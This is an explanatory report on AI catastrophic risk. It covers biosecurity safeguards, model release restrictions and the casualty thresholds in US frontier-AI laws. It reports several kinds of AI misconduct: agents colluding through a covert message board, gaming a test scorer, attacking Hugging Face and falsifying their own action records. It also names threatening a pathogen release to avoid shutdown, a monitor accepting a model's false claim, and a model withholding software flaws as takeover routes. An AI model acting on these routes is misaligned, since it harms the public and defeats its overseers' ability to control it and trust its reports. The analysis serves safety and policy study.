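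Anthropic found that the misuse filters it uses to stop customers from hacking with Claude Fable 5 would also have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A monitor that looked for sabotage and recklessness in the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real.

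## Do safeguards against biological weapons help against a misaligned AI?

Anthropic designed its hacking filters to stop human customers, but they would also have blocked its own misaligned models. Safeguards against biological weapons could similarly help against a misaligned AI, since it might also try to obtain a pathogen. However, people developed most of these safeguards to stop terrorists, and some work only against human attackers.

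### Three layers of protection

The first layer of safeguards is in the AI model and the service around it. A developer can remove papers on dangerous biology from the training data, so that the model never learns what is in them. The developer can also use refusal training and classifiers. Filtering the training data is the bluntest method, because vaccine researchers need many of the same papers. But it is probably the hardest to undo, since restoring missing knowledge takes more work than training away refusals. A model that can search the web may still find some of that knowledge there.

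The second layer is screening by DNA suppliers. Researchers often buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Before filling an order, a company can compare it with known dangerous sequences and check that the customer is a real laboratory with a good reason to want it. According to *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), many companies already screen for suspicious orders, but some do not.

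The third layer is in society and matters once a pathogen is spreading. Routine testing of sewage and patients can reveal an unfamiliar disease while it is still rare. Good respirators let nurses and power station workers work safely during an outbreak. Ventilation, filters and germicidal ultraviolet light make it harder for viruses to spread indoors. Fast vaccine production shortens the time people have to rely on these other measures. *Biosecurity and AI* points out that respiratory viruses, such as those that cause flu and COVID-19, already kill more than half a million people a year, so cleaner indoor air would save lives even without an attack.

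*Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the first two layers "critical choke points" but argues that no single measure is enough.

### What experts expect the safeguards to achieve

The best-known estimate covers the first two layers. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. It asked how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

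The respondents then considered thirteen scenarios for what AI might be able to do by early 2026. The experts' median estimate rose to 1.5% in several of them, including one in which a model matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to work out why an experiment has gone wrong. The median respondent did not expect this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

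The experts also imagined that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. Without further safeguards, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% a year. It fell to 0.4% if developers kept the weights of frontier models private and protected the models against jailbreaks, and if major economies required DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers. Together, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the risk AI had added. Since each such epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, a reduction of 0.85 percentage points would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year.

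That result depends on closed weights, which would be hard to ensure while Chinese companies publish the weights of models not far behind the frontier. A supplier's screening would still work if someone used an open-weight model, but there would be fewer other safeguards to catch anything it missed.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, reports that the generalists expected a similar increase in risk from new AI abilities. The experts and generalists disagreed much more in a later survey, when they predicted what novices could do in a laboratory.

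### Righetti's model of a lone attacker

Righetti, one of the survey's authors, also built a model that separates the risk into steps. It covers attacks by one to five people who are not acting for a state or a terrorist organization, and counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people. The model needs six estimates:

1. **How many people there are at each level of training.** Righetti uses about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with science or engineering degrees and 200 million others.
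2. **What share could make a virus in a laboratory.** He estimates 20%, 1% and 0.1% for the three groups.
3. **What share someone would catch or stop anyway.** This is between one-third and two-thirds, depending on the group.
4. **What share of those left would try in a given year.** He estimates about three in ten million of the biologists, three in a hundred million of the graduates and one in a hundred million of the others.
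5. **How likely an attack is to become an epidemic.** His estimate is 20%.
6. **How many people would die if it did.** He uses 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million.

The first three steps leave about 89,000 people who could carry out such an attack. Adding the other three gives a 0.15% chance of an epidemic each year and an expected toll of about 2,000 deaths. Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million would give 3,750, but Righetti's figure is lower because it is the median of many simulations with varying inputs.

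Righetti then supposes that AI teaches another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps attackers plan the operation. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises about sevenfold, to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise by 12,000 to 14,000. The risk grows more slowly than the number of capable people because most newcomers belong to groups that seldom attempt such attacks, even though he assumes easier access would double the share of graduates who try.

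He values the additional deaths at about $100 billion a year, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If AI also helped people find new dangerous viruses, the expected death toll could reach 50,000 a year. Biosecurity experts he interviewed stressed that no single technical barrier stops every attack, so AI that removes two barriers can add more risk than the sum of the risks from removing each one alone.

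Six experts and five superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records) reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower estimates. With AI help, their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. All these numbers are very uncertain. Righetti's own range for the chance with AI help is 0.15% to 13%.

The least certain input may be how many people would attempt a biological attack. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences each year, yet such attacks are extremely rare. Trained biologists have the skills, so most of them presumably refrain because they have no wish to attack, and AI that teaches laboratory skills would not change that.

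### Does AI help novices in the laboratory?

Righetti's scenario assumes that AI can teach the practical skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a gene therapy virus instead of a dangerous one. About half the participants had only the internet, while the others also had leading models from mid-2025 with the safety classifiers turned off. Neither group received laboratory training except in safety.

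AI did not raise the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI may have helped modestly with parts of the work. Of the people with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

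These results surprised most forecasters. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict what share of participants would complete the core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
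| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who know this work best, were the least accurate, perhaps because experts forget how hard it is to begin. There were only 17 virologists, so the difference between the groups could be partly due to chance.

After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their initial answers had differed from each other by far more than this, with a quarter of respondents putting the risk at 0.005% or lower and another quarter at 1% or higher. The question also covered laboratory accidents, which safeguards against terrorists would mostly not prevent.

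The 0.3% figure also fits poorly with the earlier study's forecast. Experts in that study had said the risk would be 1.5% if a model matched the best virologists on the test. A model had done so by the time of the later survey, but the median forecast was no higher than the original baseline. The comparison is loose because the two surveys asked different people slightly different questions. Even so, forecasters may react less to a high test score than they expect to beforehand. Laboratory results seem to affect their forecasts more. Their median risk estimate would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that AI raised completion from 5% to 25%.

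Trials without laboratory work found much larger benefits. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so many participants were not getting the models' full benefit.

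The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write workable instructions for recreating a virus when they used AI, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), tested practical skill by asking employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein fragment. It had too few participants to settle whether AI improves practical skill.

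One explanation for the contrast is that people have to learn laboratory skills by practicing, however good the written advice is. But the advice in the large trial was often wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports an analysis of the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. For one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but only 29 of them used a combination of materials and a method that could work. Twelve succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29.

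The notebooks cannot show whether the others would have made practical mistakes later, so 41% may be too high. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the errors that misled participants, and answer badly written questions better. The trial is good evidence about mid-2025 models, then, but weaker evidence about current ones. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak go further and warn against relying on inexperience as a defense, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

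Nearly 90% of participants in the computer-based study reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. Only 11% had used Claude Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic introduced its stricter ASL-3 standard, so this finding is weak evidence about the newer safeguards.

### Which layers would stop a misaligned AI?

These trials measured how much AI helps people who lack knowledge. A misaligned AI might instead have extensive knowledge of virology but lack a laboratory and the physical ability to work in one.

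A misaligned AI would also remove the strongest protection in Righetti's model, which is that few people want to cause an epidemic. His figures imply roughly one attack every 130 years without AI help. That low rate is no longer reassuring if one very capable system has a reason to obtain a pathogen and can run thousands of copies of itself.

Redwood Research's notes on takeover suggest that killing people might help a weaker AI win a struggle for power, so an AI could have a reason to use a biological weapon even if it didn't hate humans. A pathogen would harm the AI's opponents but leave computers and power lines intact. The AI might not even have to release it, since a credible threat could make a government hesitate to shut the AI down.

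Refusals offer little protection against a misaligned AI. A model that has hidden its real aims from its developer could refuse to help terrorists for years and still use its knowledge of biological weapons itself. Classifiers are separate programs, so they might catch it, but only if the developer runs them on the model's own work as well as on customers' conversations. Such gaps can occur, since contractors gained access to Mythos Preview without its biological filters. To guard against takeover, a developer would have to keep these filters on during internal deployment, even when they got in the way of its own researchers.

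Filtering virology out of a model's training data can help against both a terrorist using the model and a model pursuing a hidden aim of its own, because the model lacks the filtered knowledge in either case. This protection probably weakens as models improve, since a model able to outwit governments could read the missing papers or work out much of what they contain.

Screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences works the same way whether an AI or a terrorist places the order, so it could stop either. Checks on the customer are easier to defeat, because an AI with money could persuade a real scientist to order on its behalf, and the scientist might not know who the client was. An AI might also attack the screening software, which few terrorists could do.

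Suppliers become more important as biological work is automated. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), AI agents may increasingly coordinate whole biological projects, from planning experiments to running automated laboratories. The industry group is concerned about human attackers, but a misaligned agent could use the same equipment with fewer human helpers. Laboratories that accept work over the internet would then need to check their customers, as DNA companies do.

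Physical defenses are the safeguards most likely to work against both human attackers and a misaligned AI. A respirator filters out a virus regardless of who made it, and ventilation works even if nobody has identified the attacker. Other safeguards, such as outbreak monitoring and vaccine design, are less dependable against a hostile AI because they rely on computers. An AI that can hack hospitals could falsify test results or delay a vaccine. Stockpiled respirators and simple air filters have no software to attack. People worried about an AI takeover therefore have reason to favor equipment that people can distribute before a crisis and use without a network.

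### Would a capable AI need a pathogen?

The main objection is that blocking biological weapons won't stop an AI that has many other options. It might hack infrastructure, build its own weapons, or gain power peacefully because companies and governments keep handing it more work. Nobody can prepare a separate defense against every plan a much more intelligent opponent might think of.

A pathogen might also be a poor weapon for a moderately capable AI. Until robots can run power stations and chip factories, an AI that killed most people would lose the workers who keep its computers running. An early system might therefore be unwilling to use a pathogen, and a later one might not need to.

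The objection is strong for a superintelligence but weaker for the AI systems that would come before it. An AI that is hurried and in a weak position may have only a few workable plans. If defenses make a biological attack unreliable, it must choose a slower or more conspicuous plan, which gives people more time to notice and switch it off. Good defenses would also make a threat to release a pathogen less frightening. Nobody has measured how often such defenses would prevent a takeover, and it depends on how quickly AI moves from dangerous to unstoppable.

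In estimates for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt expects the struggle for power to kill about 25% of people on average, or two billion, if nothing else has already killed everyone. If pathogens caused half of those deaths and physical defenses prevented half of the pathogen deaths, the defenses would save roughly 500 million people, even if the AI still won.

The same defenses would do much less to prevent extinction. Greenblatt puts the chance that the struggle kills everyone at 5%, compared with 15% for industrial expansion after the AI has won. Respirators would not save people if that expansion boiled the oceans. Preventing every death in the struggle would remove only about a fifth of his total extinction risk from takeover, unless it also stopped the AI from winning.

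A government does not have to settle these questions before it buys respirators and cleans indoor air. Shulman and Thornley's figures showed that preventing another pandemic like COVID-19 would pay for the pandemic measures in their package, so any protection against a hostile AI comes at no extra cost. A donor who cares only about extinction has a harder choice, because the same money could fund alignment research and reduce the chance that a misaligned AI exists.

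## Does restricting who can use a model reduce the risk of takeover?

Refusals and DNA screening limit what people can do with a model. A developer can also limit who can use it, with options that range from keeping the model inside the company to letting anyone download it.

| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | The developer's own staff | Decide every use | An internal OpenAI model that took part in the Hugging Face break-in |
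| Selected users | Organizations the developer chooses | Monitor them and cut off access | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Identity checks | Anyone who passes a check | The same | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
| Public service | Anyone with an account | Filter requests, close accounts, withdraw the model | Claude Fable 5 |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with enough hardware | Nothing about copies people already have | GLM-5.3 |

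Only the last option is irreversible. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) notes that users could turn off the safety filter in an early version of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting a few lines of code.

Identity checks can also be hard to carry out. According to *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026), the US government put export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026, and the company had to suspend them for everyone because it could not verify users' nationality in real time.

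### When is a restriction worth its cost?

Anderljung and Hazell divide misuse into three stages, which they call the misuse chain. Someone first gets the abilities they need, then uses them to cause harm, and afterwards society responds. Release restrictions act at the first stage. Spam filters and software fixes act at the second, and criminal penalties at the third.

Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to act late in the chain, because by then it is clearer who is doing harm. A question about breaking into a network could come from a criminal or from the person who defends it, and a developer often can't tell which. Restrictions on abilities therefore tend to block a lot of legitimate use. To weigh this cost, they multiply two ratios:

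- The **value ratio** is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use.
- The **targetedness ratio** is the share of the harm that a restriction prevents divided by the share of the benefit that it removes.

The product is the harm prevented per dollar of benefit lost. Suppose a model would bring $10 billion of benefits and $1 billion of expected harm a year. Withholding it would prevent all of the harm but lose all of the benefits, so the product is 0.1. A filter that stops 90% of the harm and 5% of the benefits would prevent $900 million of harm and lose $500 million of benefits, so the product is 1.8.

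Withholding the model can be better than filtering even when the filter has the higher ratio. If expected harm exceeded $95 billion a year, the tenth that got past the filter would outweigh all the remaining benefit.

Anderljung and Hazell think restrictions on abilities are most justified when the harm is severe, later measures work poorly, and the restriction can be narrow. They give nuclear weapons as an example of the first two conditions. Governments try to stop these weapons from spreading because defenses are unreliable and retaliation is dangerous. A plague is similar, because punishing the attackers afterwards does not save the victims. With hacking, by contrast, defenders can fix the flaws that attackers would use, so a temporary restriction is attractive if defenders use the time to fix them.

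### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted who could use Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first AI model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon. In its announcement, quoted by Willison (2026), the company warned that the abilities might spread "beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely."

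Anthropic gave the model to organizations that could use it to secure their own software, instead of releasing it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, plus more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and the company was adding about 150 organizations.

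Some skeptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and separated two skills, the first of which is turning a known flaw into a working attack. On an index built from about fifteen hacking tests, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% range 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

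The gain was less clear for the second skill, finding flaws. Twenty-one notable organizations recorded 142% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for much more searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

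So the ability that made the model dangerous had clearly improved, but some of the benefit to defenders may have come from Anthropic's money. A company could pay for a similar search with an older model, though it would get less help judging which flaws matter. Epoch AI considers that judgment one of Mythos Preview's real advantages.

The strict limit on access lasted about nine weeks, until Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on June 9. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) notes that the company had recently thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. Fable 5 passes risky requests about hacking and biology to a weaker model. According to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), its safeguards leave at least 95% of sessions unaffected, although Anthropic admits they also block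 some harmless requests.

If those safeguards stop even half of the harm from misuse, their targetedness ratio is at least ten, while withholding the model from everyone has a ratio of one. That is a good argument for the change, as long as the safeguards keep working. Anthropic still restricts the versions without them. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that security teams and life scientists must apply for them through verification programs.

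### How long does a restriction last?

Restricting access to one model, like securing its weights, protects against misuse only until a less careful developer offers a similar model. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. In August, four months after the Mythos Preview announcement, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 with downloadable weights.

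Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview on a set of known browser flaws. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open-weight models are dangerous, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

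Several groups have measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in general capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a broad index and looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

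Open-weight models seem to trail the frontier by somewhat longer in hacking than in general. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on short hacking tasks and simulated attacks on company networks. It found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap of six to seven months using Epoch AI's index of hacking tests. Earlier estimates of the general delay come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

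| Measured by | Date | Ability | How far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

These figures may not apply to biological weapons, which matter more for mass casualties. There is less evidence on these weapons, but it is not reassuring. The safety nonprofit SaferAI judged that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was only a few months behind leading closed models in both hacking and biology. GLM-5.2 refused none of the sensitive tasks in either field, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

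A head start of a few months is useful only if defenders finish their repairs in time. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could attack a widely used browser through flaws whose fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Finding 10,000 flaws therefore achieves much less if the repairs take months to arrive. In biology, the equivalent repairs are vaccines, respirators and better screening of DNA orders, most of which take longer than a software update.

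Some open-weight developers have tried a compromise. Moonshot AI deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before publishing its weights (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). This keeps most of the benefits of an open model, but users may be able to restore that ability. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell) gives this problem as a reason for not publishing the weights of high-risk systems.

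### An unreleased model can still act

A takeover does not need an outside attacker and can begin during internal deployment. The harm could be enormous, but withholding the model from customers may prevent almost none of it.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the clearest example so far. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous abilities in AI, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days, and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

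OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test, using several models, including an internal one it called highly persistent. The company meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some found a way to communicate through shared company software. Many of those agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they had started looking for ways to cheat.

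On July 8 one agent set up a message board. Over the next five days roughly 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked ruining their own scores by running experiments to get information for the group.

The agents soon worked out how to get the correct answers, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check their methods. The attack on Hugging Face began on July 11 as part of their effort to get around this supposed check, and about 700 agents joined it. OpenAI had earlier reported that the agents' goal was to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, but METR concluded that their main goal seemed to be to understand how the scorer worked.

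That is very different from wanting to rule the world. But the agents showed several abilities that a system attempting a takeover would need. They cooperated on a large scale, and many joined the attack although they recognized it was outside their assigned tasks. They also researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records METR evaluated contained small falsifications.

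Investigators could not read more than a thousand very long records themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and these agents were often unreliable. Their data also left out some activity. The exact numbers are therefore uncertain, but these problems do not cast doubt on the main fact that hundreds of agents attacked another company.

OpenAI's customers had no part in the attack. A rule against releasing the internal model would have made no difference, because OpenAI itself was running it. A better barrier between the test and the internet, or someone watching the agents' messages to one another, might have stopped the attack.

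For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used agents internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing.

### What restrictions can still do against a takeover

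Limiting access helps in some takeover scenarios. A company cannot switch off copies of a model that other people hold, whether the weights were stolen or openly released. If a misaligned model were released with open weights, other people would hold copies from the start, and some might remove its remaining safeguards or deliberately let it act without human control.

Restricting who can use a model reduces the risk of takeover less than it appears to. The strongest systems are the most likely to take over, and those are closed models, perhaps including some that developers have not released. Keeping weights private would still matter if the first system able to take over was safe but a later open-weight copycat was not.

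Giving defenders more time helps against both threats. A hospital that has repaired its software is harder for either a criminal or a misaligned AI to attack. The repairs offer less protection against an AI that can find flaws Mythos Preview missed. And if a model used to inspect critical software had hidden aims, it could report most of the flaws and keep a few for itself, so defenders would need to check its work with other tools.

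A narrower restriction targets AI research. According to *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 also gives weaker answers than Mythos 5 on building cutting-edge AI. That could slow outsiders who want to build a more powerful system. It does not slow Anthropic, whose staff can use Mythos 5, so its effect on takeover risk depends on whether Anthropic is more careful than the developers the restriction slows.

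### Concentrated power and hidden problems

Restricting a model also gives an advantage to whoever can still use it. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Project Glasswing as limiting Mythos Preview to "a few major technology companies." In June the program expanded to organizations in more than fifteen countries, but Anthropic still chose who could join. If a model could do the work of a government or an army, restricting access in the same way could let a few people take permanent control.

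Restricting access can also deprive smaller organizations of a means of defense. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used an open-weight model to help defend itself during the July break-in. A company under attack has good reason to want a model that nobody else can withdraw or filter. Someone worried about mass casualties may still think this benefit too small to justify publishing a model that could help make a pathogen, since a vetting program can give defenders access and should keep terrorists out.

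Restricting access also means that fewer people can look for faults. A skeptic quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* complained that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model that outsiders could not evaluate. This was only partly right, because AISI did test the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement in simulated attacks. In one simulation, the model succeeded in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed each time.

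A government institute can confirm that a model is good at hacking, but it may not find every strange behavior that millions of users would run into. Some safety research also requires access to the model's weights. Anderljung and Hazell warn that keeping academics away from frontier models could reduce society's ability to understand them. This matters especially for takeover risk, because the developer did not intend the relevant faults and may not have noticed them.

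A company can give outside researchers access without releasing the model to everyone. OpenAI did this after the break-in, and METR praised it for sharing over a thousand unedited records. However, OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions other than what the report pointed out. METR also admitted that, while editing, it had considered whether harsh treatment might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

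A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have the kind of access and independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. The commenter argued that legislators should consider requiring this for serious incidents if companies would not grant it voluntarily.

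## Do casualty thresholds in AI laws also cover extinction?

The first American laws on frontier models mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Legislators have tied these duties to a threshold of harm, usually more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Extinction would exceed the casualty threshold, so the laws logically cover it. How much they help to prevent it depends on the rest of their definition of a covered risk, and on what developers must do about such a risk.

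### From "mass casualties" to 50 people

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the bill as it stood that June, lists four kinds of "critical harm":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
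- the same toll from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a person did it
- other grave harms of comparable severity

This version gave no number for mass casualties. It would have barred developers from releasing a model or using it commercially if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and in 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which relies on disclosure instead of a ban.

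The July draft of SB 53 set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). By September the threshold was more than 50, according to the committee's second analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Most of the other late changes favored the companies. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

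New York made a similar exchange, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version in March 2026. The amendments lowered the threshold from 100 people to more than 50, but removed the act's yearly audits and its ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk.

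Illinois passed its own law, SB 315, in 2026, and it requires yearly audits. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June and introduced a bill based on it, the FRONTIER Act, in July. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definition of catastrophic risk largely matched the states'. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that the draft uses the same casualty threshold of more than 50 people. In October, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers.

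| Law or bill | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Strongest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 version | "Mass casualties" | $500 million or more | Ban on release if the risk is unreasonable |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Published safety plan |
| SB 53, enacted September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Published safety plan |
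| RAISE Act, December 2025 | 100 or more | $1 billion or more | Ban on deployment if the risk is unreasonable |
| RAISE Act, March 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Published safety plan |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Similar to California | Similar to California | Yearly audits |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Court order to block a model |

Lowering the RAISE Act's threshold from 100 people to 50 could matter if an AI agent broke into a hospital network and sixty patients died, but it makes no difference to a takeover that kills billions. Replacing a ban with a duty to publish matters far more for takeover risk, so the act probably became weaker against extinction even though its definition of catastrophe became broader.

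### SB 53 clause by clause

New York's amended act and Anthropic's draft both borrow from SB 53, so its wording is the most important to read closely. The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of AGORA's archive of AI laws.

A catastrophic risk must first be "foreseeable and material," but the law sets no minimum probability. A developer would struggle to argue that nobody could foresee a takeover, because the legislature's findings mention loss of control and several companies publish assessments of it. The argument might work for a route to takeover that nobody had described in advance. This gap matters because a system more intelligent than its developers would probably find such a route.

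The risk must come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. Deployment here means making the model available to someone else, but the other three terms cover a model that never leaves the company, which matters a great deal for AI takeover. The model must "materially contribute" to the harm but need not be its only cause, so the law still applies if human attackers carry out most of the attack.

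The next requirement is a toll of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property. Most takeovers would probably meet it, but a peaceful one might not. An AI that stole more than $1 billion while taking power would meet it through the loss of property alone. But humanity could lose its future without any deaths or theft to count, if companies and governments lawfully handed an AI more and more control until they could no longer take it back.

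The harm must also arise from a "single incident." The July draft had said "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct," and SB 1047 had counted cyberattacks spread over several related incidents. The shorter wording makes it unclear whether a series of attacks that each kill twenty people would count, or a slow takeover in which an AI gathers money and influence for years before anyone dies. A court could treat the AI's original escape as the incident from which all the later deaths arose. That reading would be fair if the AI had escaped, but strained if people had simply kept giving it more work.

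Finally, the incident must involve a model doing at least one of three things:

1. **Giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.** This is mainly a misuse clause. It would cover the four people with a plague in an airport, if they killed enough people.
2. **Carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.** A misaligned agent could do this, and so could an agent that a criminal set loose and left running.
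3. **Evading the control of its developer or user.** This is the takeover clause, and it applies even if the model commits no crime.

The second item does not seem to cover a cyberattack in which a person directs the model at every step. The July draft was broader and included models able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack." Legislators narrowed the law's coverage of misuse but left the words about evading control almost unchanged, the opposite of what someone worried only about terrorists and criminals would have wanted.

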